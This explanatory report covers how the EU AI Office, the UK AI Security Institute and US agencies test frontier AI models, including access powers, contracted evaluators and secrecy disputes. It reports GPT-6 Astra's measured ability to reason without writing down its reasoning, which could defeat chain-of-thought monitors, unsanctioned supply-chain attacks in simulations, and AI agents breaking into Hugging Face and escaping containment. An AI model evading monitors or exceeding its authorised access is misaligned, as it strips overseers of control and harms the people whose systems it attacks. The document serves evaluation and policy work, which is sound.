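# How governments test frontier AI models: outside experts, adversarial testing, risk modelling and the limits of verification

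## What governments test for and the terms used

Since late 2023, governments have tested the most capable AI models, often before their public release. They check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Three public bodies lead the work: the European Union's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that shares the job with American security agencies.

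OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model on 3 September 2026, includes test results from UK AISI. Astra reasons in writing before it answers, and OpenAI uses software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of unauthorised behaviour. UK AISI measured two abilities that could defeat such monitoring. The first was solving competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Astra succeeded about half the time on problems that take a person roughly 31 minutes, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same success rate on problems that take under 4 minutes. The second was keeping written reasoning within a set constraint when told to, which Astra did in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

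UK AISI concluded that OpenAI's Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. But testing time was short, and the institute did not finish the tests in which the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with software tools. When Astra was released, the institute therefore made no claim about whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch it in practice.

A government that tests a model wants to know what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, how it behaves unsupervised, and how much harm could follow. The time available limits how thoroughly testers can answer these questions. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes a three-tier plan. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, testers spend another week or two on tailored attacks and a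 closer reading of what the model did. Full expert testing, sometimes with human volunteers, can take several weeks. The institute called this plan an ideal it was still working towards, and it did not yet know how often a quicker test would miss something that a more thorough one would catch.

### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, as GPT-6 Astra was in September 2026. Governments define the category differently. UK AISI picks models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide, and acknowledges that this could miss some dangerous systems. EU law places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The US defines a "covered frontier model" by its hacking ability alone, so a model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking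 could fall under the EU definition but not the US one.

A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, whether or not it would normally agree to do it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an example from April 2026. Testers had Anthropic's model attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

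*Elicitation* covers everything testers do to bring out a model's best performance, including their choice of prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. In the network test, UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and its performance was still improving at that limit. Its three successes in ten attempts are therefore a lower bound, and an attacker with more money might do better. Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

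*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Astra, for instance, has a fast filter that picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a second model, which can block the answer. Safeguards also make capability harder to measure. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how involved in making biological weapons, with 80% as the warning mark. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, above the mark. Government testers often avoid this problem by switching safeguards off. The AI Security Institute tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*.

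*Adversarial testing*, or red teaming, means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. Before Astra's launch, four private firms looked for "jailbreaks", methods that get a model to give help it should refuse, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI itself found some that produced help with hacking, and says it then put countermeasures in place.

A *risk model* describes the steps that lead from a capability to a harm, with estimates of how likely each step is and how large the harm would be. OpenAI, for example, assumes that a beginner trying to produce a known pathogen would be held back mainly by a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, so several of its biology tests measure how well an AI model can work out why an experiment failed. If that assumption is wrong, the tests don't measure the main obstacle.

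A *threshold* is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a company or government must act. One of the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model built a complete attack on a web browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account, and concludes that it reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI set that threshold itself, but UK AISI has argued that governments should have a large part in setting thresholds, a role that 27 countries and the EU recognised at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

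*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. A tester might give one group of beginners a chatbot and another group only internet search, set both the same harmless laboratory task, and compare how many finish it. A model can score highly on written questions and still provide little uplift if the answers were already easy to find or if people don't ask it the right questions.

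### Capability, propensity and risk

Capability is what a model can do, propensity is what it tends to do without being told to, and risk is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. People regularly confuse the three, but a test of one is often poor evidence about the others.

An experiment in Astra's system card shows the difference between propensity and capability. OpenAI set up a decoy server to see whether Astra would break into it during other work, and found that it had little tendency to do so, which is a finding about propensity. To study how the model behaves during such an attack, researchers had to instruct it to attack. The break-ins that followed are evidence of its capability.

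Propensity is much harder to measure than capability because it varies with the situation. When OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they had with Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a result from 28 September 2026 in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software that the target depends on) more often in the institute's simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings can be right, since a model may behave better in routine coding and worse in simulated hacking. Testers can prove that a capability exists with one successful attack, but they cannot prove that a bad tendency is absent, however many runs the model completes without misbehaving.

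The risk from a model depends on conditions in the world as well as on what the model can do. The simulated network that Mythos Preview took over had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could beat good defences. To estimate the risk, an analyst would also need to know how many networks are that weak, who can get hold of the model, and what those people want. AISI says it cannot translate test results into assessments of risk without detailed risk modelling.

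The distinction also matters because testers have to examine two kinds of harm, which OpenAI treats separately for Astra. A person may misuse the model, or the model may do something harmful that nobody authorised. The risk of misuse depends on the model's capability, the person's intentions and the strength of the safeguards. The model's own inclinations affect that risk only to the extent that they lead it to refuse. Unauthorised action can happen without an ill-intentioned person, and a filter built to catch dangerous requests does little when the request was innocent.

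### The three bodies

The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission has asked for 38 more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning and research group, told Soares that with so few people the office should concentrate on the handful of companies building the most capable models.

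Much of what the office will check comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and names four risks that their providers must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people. The Commission's description of the legal duties, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, adds threats to fundamental rights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing, although the Act binds it all the same. (The EU has another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated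 content, with over 180 signatories. It has nothing to do with testing models for danger.)

UK AISI is a testing institute inside the British government. It has no power to compel anyone and examines models with their developers' agreement. Its work covers chemical and biological misuse, hacking, models that act on their own, effects on individuals and society, and the strength of safeguards. Because it is part of the state, its testers can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack. It does not certify models as safe, and in 2024 it judged the science too young for that. According to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers use the findings to inform policy, and the institute shares them with AI companies, national security agencies and foreign governments.

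In the US, several agencies divide the job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the civilian part. CAISSI, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, particularly Chinese ones. The classified part comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the order may not be read as authorising a compulsory licence. Participating developers give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90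 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Public evidence suggests that the classified benchmark covers only hacking, which leaves biology and chemistry largely to CAISSI and any undisclosed work by other agencies.

Government testing of this kind is about three years old. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by February 2024 the institute had begun testing models before release. In April 2024 it agreed to work with a new American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, and later that year the two jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes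 New U.S. Government Taskforce* records. Its present name, CAISSI, appears to follow Trump's decision in September 2026 to call the technology "super intelligence", which Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* describes. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, at first without penalties. In April 2026 the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview alarmed officials in Washington, and the executive order came within two months. In July agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. A few days later, on 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU duties.

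### The kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | Question it addresses | Who usually produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk models | How could a capability lead to harm, how likely is that, and how bad would it be? | Providers, UK AISI, outside specialists |
| Automated capability tests | What can the model do? | Providers, UK AISI, CAISSI, private testing firms |
| Trials with human participants | How much does the model improve what people can do? | Providers, UK AISI, research groups |
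| Adversarial testing of safeguards | Can a determined user get harmful help? | Providers, private red-teaming firms, UK AISI |
| Simulations of unauthorised behaviour | What does the model do when nobody has asked for harm? | Providers, UK AISI |
| Incident reports | What has already gone wrong? | Whoever ran the model, its victims, outside investigators |

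## Legal powers and access to the models

Almost all of this evidence depends on models owned by private companies, so a government that wants to run its own tests needs access to them. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand access, though using that power may be harder in practice. UK AISI and the American agencies have to ask for it, and for a few weeks in autumn 2026 it looked as though the British would have to wait until after the Americans to get it.

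### The EU procedure

The AI Office prefers to start informally. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice" for the office, which has held them since 2025. Providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the office should learn about a new model well before customers do.

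Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and any further information it needs to check that a provider is meeting its duties. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. Accounts differ on what happens if a company doesn't reply. According to the Mondaq briefing, a company can be fined for not replying. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission first sends a new request, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores that one too.

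Article 92 of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*) lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check a provider's compliance when the information from Article 91 requests is insufficient, or investigate systemic risks to the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The systemic-risk ground doesn't require earlier information requests, so the office could go straight to testing a model that worried it, although lawyers tend to describe the procedure as a series of escalating steps. The office must consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, and may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

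Before asking for access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and other precautions. The request for access must state the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal.

If the office finds a problem, the Commission can require the provider to correct it and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Article 93 gives the Commission these powers and also lets it make a provider's promises binding. If the provider breaks those promises or turns out to have given misleading information, the Commission can reopen the case.

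Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules deliberately or negligently, or for obstructing an evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out details of the procedure that the Act left open. The Commission first sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages, and can ask to see the Commission's file, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read the confidential parts. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. Each new step, even a request for information, restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

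All this is slow compared with the pace at which companies release models. In an emergency, the Commission can order a provider to keep a model off the market as an interim measure, even before it opens proceedings. It needs an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a *prima facie* finding (one that looks sound at first sight) that the provider has broken the law. The regulation sets a 21-day minimum for replies to preliminary findings but no such wait for interim measures.

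The reach of these powers before a model goes on sale is unsettled and untested in court. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts argue the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This is hard to reconcile with the interim power to stop a model from reaching the market, which would be of little use if the Commission had to wait for the launch.

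### What the AI Office can ask to see

The Act mentions only interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The Implementing Regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for access through a programming interface (which developers use to send a model automated requests), internal access, the source code, the model's weights (the numbers set during training), and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

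The regulation also allows access to everything the provider's own employees have, and does not rule out more. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, testing whether a chatbot refuses to discuss nerve agents would probably not justify demanding the source code.

A provider could also technically comply but make a serious test impossible, for example by slowing the model down. UK AISI's tests of long network attacks would be unworkable over a throttled connection. The Commission can therefore set minimum speeds and capacities, and providers must not impose constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation.

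The Commission can also have the provider switch off its logging, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. Providers ordinarily record what users type. With records of the government testers' prompts, a company could train its model on the test questions or block the particular attacks that worked. With logging off, however, the company is less able to notice if somebody steals its model through the tester's account. It has to rely on the security precautions of the Commission and its experts, who must commit to maintaining them.

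### What each level of access can reveal

| Access | What a tester can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as customers do and attack the safeguards they face | Whether a failure shows lack of ability or a refusal |
| Version without safeguards | Measure dangerous abilities directly | How well the product on sale resists misuse |
| Internal reasoning | See where an attempt went wrong and whether the model mentions being in a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
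| Weights | Retrain the model, study its internal calculations and estimate what a thief could do with it | How well the company's separate filters and account monitoring work |

A tester who has only the public interface can still show that a model's safeguards failed if the model gives a working attack to someone with an ordinary account. The results are harder to interpret when the model produces no such attack. Astra's refusals, for example, made it unclear whether its score on OpenAI's weapons questions was above or below the warning mark. A version that did not refuse would have helped to settle this.

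Switching off the filters may not be enough to get a version without safeguards. Filters are separate programs around the model, but training also teaches the model itself to refuse some requests. Undoing that takes more training, which the provider or someone else with the weights has to do. Testers therefore need to know exactly what the provider has removed, since "without safeguards" can mean a model that has no filters but still refuses many questions.

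The model's written reasoning is most useful for understanding why it failed. An agent that scores zero on a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may have misread the instructions or run out of budget one step from the end, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. Providers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so testers have to ask for the full text. The reasoning is becoming somewhat less useful, because models such as Astra can do more of their work without writing it down.

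A tester who has the model's weights no longer depends on the provider's choice of version. The tester can also check whether a little extra training brings out an ability that prompting did not, although even this would not settle every doubt about capability. The weights are also what a provider most fears losing, and having testers work on the provider's own machines would reduce the risk of theft. Access to the hosting infrastructure also lets testers confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get.

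### The first information requests

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, but sources disagree on the day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which fits the press reports. Euractiv reported on 26 August that the Commission had acted that week, and Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported the same day that more than 30 companies had received requests. The Mondaq briefing's date of 29 August must therefore be wrong.

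Most of the 30-odd companies got questions about copyright and training data. A smaller group, including developers of some of the most advanced models, got questions about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these companies protect their models and premises to stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use of a model after release. She did not name the recipients, and said the Commission had left some providers out because it was already in close contact with them.

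The most important question for testing is what access outside evaluators had and for how long. When a provider says that outside experts examined its model, readers need to know whether those experts had a public account for three days or the model's weights for a month. The AI Office can now require the provider to answer.

According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had replied by November and the office was analysing their replies. The office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. Some outlets called this an investigation, but when Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* appeared in December, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the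 replies. That rules out an Article 92 evaluation of either company up to then, and there is no public sign of one for any other provider.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Such proceedings can lead to a fine without the Commission having tested anything, so the first big case under these rules may depend on documents alone.

The EU AI Office is nonetheless preparing to test models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model evaluations, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside assessors work inside a company with access like an employee's. Understaffing is a plausible reason for the slow start. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the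 office's projected staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than the office now has for all its work.

### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers.

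The benchmarking process must set the level of hacking ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, before deciding whether a model has reached that level. The order contains no public definition, so a company can't work out for itself whether its model qualifies, but it can ask the government under the framework.

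A developer with a covered model may then give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" before passing the model to other "trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of power companies, banks and other critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before this limited release, which may itself come well before the public one. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the terms. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some in the industry had pushed to cut the earlier draft's 90 days to 14.

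Thirty days would be enough for the several weeks of expert testing that UK AISI has described as its most thorough tier. But the order does not specify a level of access, so it is unclear what testers could do in that time. It does not mention weights, source code or versions without safeguards, and the developer and the government presumably negotiate access to all three. The result of a test of hacking ability could depend on whether the model has its safeguards.

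The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short.

Still, cooperation is not entirely voluntary, because a company deciding whether to cooperate will know that the government has other ways to stop a release. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports, perhaps about the same episode, that the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

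The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that talks on the next steps were under way. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, however, told Axios that the company had submitted Astra for review and that the process had been "productive".

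Later steps have relied on the companies' own controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the six signatories of a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) in December and agreed on some dates with them. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones gives government testers access to a model.

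### The argument over secrecy

The White House did not answer CBS News' repeated requests for comment, so most of the case for secrecy has to be inferred from the order's terms and from how hacking tests work. A benchmark loses its value once developers can train on it. Its tasks may also contain real, unfixed software flaws, and a published threshold would show foreign intelligence services which abilities the NSA considers dangerous. The order also addresses companies' worries by promising them confidentiality, protection of their intellectual property, and precautions against insiders. Developers are free to refuse, and might well do so without these promises. The Congressional Research Service points out that a federal store of sensitive details about models would itself attract attackers.

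Critics worry mainly about errors that nobody outside can catch. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside body checks the standard or the decisions. She also objects that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although that status brings early access to the most capable models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these matters.

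There are good arguments for hiding the test tasks and the details of any flaws that the models find, but much weaker ones for hiding which companies took part, how long the testers had, or what access they got. Knowing that a hacking test lasted 20 days wouldn't help anyone cheat on it. The EU has published its rules on access in full, including the font size for a company's written reply, but those rules allow the Commission to keep the tests themselves from the provider.

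Liu's proposal would keep the benchmark classified. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would act as outside assessors, but the agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, the standards agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so the extra cost and delay should be manageable. They don't take money from AI developers, but they are less obviously independent of the government. The centres she names already work for the agencies that are building the benchmark, and the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would pick the assessors. They might catch technical mistakes but hesitate to tell a major customer that its threshold is set at the wrong level.

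### Who gets to test first

In the spring of 2026 the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The AI Office had no enforcement powers yet. OpenAI offered the EU access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but testing that model could not have shown European officials what Mythos Preview was able to do.

UK AISI had been better placed because its relationship with Anthropic had let it test Mythos Preview in April. But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the institute had not seen it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and that similar American bodies did get access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee by letter that no organisation outside the US had the model, and that the institute had tested Astra before its release. UK officials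 told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

Later that month the pressure turned out to be coming at least partly from the US government. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies unveiled on 22 September. According to Mint, a senior official said the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners got the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". UK AISI's tests of Astra weeks earlier don't necessarily contradict that, because American agencies may have finished testing Astra first.

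The security argument has some force, because if a new model can find flaws in American government networks, their defenders benefit from a head start, and each extra organisation with early access is another place from which the model could leak. But Britain also has networks to defend, and waiting in a queue leaves testers less time before release. Testers who start after the public launch can still use the product on sale, but they can no longer warn anyone before it is released.

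The policy did not last long. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed any loss of access beyond Mythos 5.1, so it's hard to say how much testing the institute missed.

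Narayan was confident about the new arrangement but said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The access resulted from conversations between governments and companies, and no British law guarantees it. Some politicians have pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to regulate American developers more strictly.

Legal powers like the EU's might not have given the British any more access to Mythos 5.1. The AI Office's authority depends on a model's connection to the European market, and Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. If a company never offers a model in Europe and the model never escapes into European systems, the office probably could not demand to test it, however dangerous it is.

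## The outside experts who do the testing

Access to a model is of little use to a government without people who can test it. Few people can build a realistic hacking test for a frontier model or judge whether its advice would help someone make a pathogen, and many of them work for AI companies or a handful of private research groups. The EU therefore relies heavily on outside experts.

Some outside experts work for the AI Office and help it check the companies. Others examine a model by agreement with the company that built it, so that the company can meet its duties under the AI Act. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, does both.

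Different rules apply to each job. When the AI Office invited experts to a summer 2026 workshop on evaluators' independence, the European Commission added a disclaimer that the workshop would not cover the requirements for experts it appoints itself.

### The AI Office's contractors

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, a call for bids (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), divides the office's outside help into six contracts, or lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use a model. The sixth is for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing models as agents.

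The contractors on the five risk lots have much the same tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model and thresholds for each danger. They build new tests that only the Commission will have, so that companies can't train on the questions. They also fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for using the test results to assess risk, with a template for reporting it. The office can order larger studies, including red-teaming and uplift trials, and it gets regular briefings on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

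*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) describes a three-year contract on the first lot. FAR.AI is a non-profit that does AI safety research and red-teaming. Its main partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. SecureBio (2026) says its work includes adapting existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, writing new ones for threats that nobody has covered, and giving tests to human experts so that the office can compare their scores with a model's.

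The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI for its work on loss of control, under contracts awarded late in 2025. EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI systems, is also a subcontractor on the CBRN lot. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) announces that the consultancy won the sociotechnical contract, which runs until the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

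| Lot | Contractors named publicly |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and EquiStamp |
| Loss of control | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI |
| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor for red-teaming |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |

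None of these accounts names the winners of the cyber-offence and software lots, or the lead contractor on manipulation. The missing name on cyber offence is unfortunate because hacking is the danger that has most alarmed governments in 2026, and outsiders can't judge whether the office has hired the right people to test for it.

### The scientific panel

The AI Act also gives the office a standing scientific panel of independent advisers. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported that the Commission had filled all 60 seats, the most the rules allow. Members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity, and the Commission pays those who take on tasks for the office.

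The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that can lead to an Article 92 evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) lets members prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of members, 31 people on a full panel, must back it before it goes to the office.

The member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel to request information from a company, and the AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only that member and the colleagues assigned to the same task, normally two, may see any confidential material the company provides. Most of the members voting on an alert may therefore have to rely on what these colleagues tell them about the evidence.

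According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members suggested questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. This was the panel's first contribution to enforcement, and a more modest one than an alert. The office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. At the meeting, on 23 November 2026, members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on each of the main risks.

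Some criticism of the panel concerns its nationality rules. Each country in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, gets at least one member if it has a suitable applicant, and no more than three. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, doubted that states as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the job. Zenner wanted the Commission to use the exception in the rules and look for people who had tested frontier models from outside the companies.

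That wish is hard to reconcile with the panel's independence rule. During their term, members can't be employed by a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. But outside testers often get their experience through agreements with the companies. Because the rule bars only contracts that "could affect" independence, the Commission has some discretion to admit these testers. It must publish each member's CV and declaration of interests, so the public can check how it uses that discretion.

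### Experts for an official evaluation

If the AI Office evaluates a model under Article 92, it can appoint panel members directly. It can also issue a call for experts, keep a standing list of them, or hire them under the EU's financial rules.

The Implementing Regulation of July 2026 requires the European Commission, when judging whether an outside expert is independent, to look at shared ownership, management, staff or resources, at earlier evaluations the expert has done for the Commission, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interest that could reasonably look like a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close family members. Before the appointment, the Commission also checks that the expert has proper information security.

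The regulation requires the Commission to consider recent contracts, but it doesn't explicitly disqualify someone who had a contract with OpenAI eight months earlier. Much will depend on how strictly the Commission interprets the Act's general independence requirement.

A company can object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if the company proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This makes it difficult for a company to remove a tester merely for being critical. The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change, for instance one who takes a job with a provider halfway through.

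### Evaluators whom companies bring in

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice explains how. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, with two exceptions.

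A company is exempt from outside testing if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code. It has to compare the two models' benchmark scores and other characteristics, such as their architecture. Companies usually have this information only about their own models, so the exemption mainly helps a company that is updating a model outsiders have already examined. Relying on this comparison to judge behaviour is risky, because two models with similar scores may act quite differently when unsupervised.

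The other exception applies when a company can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. The think tank interface recommended allowing this exception only after a four-week search. It argued that external assessment by default would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market, and that a clear accreditation scheme would help companies trust them with sensitive information.

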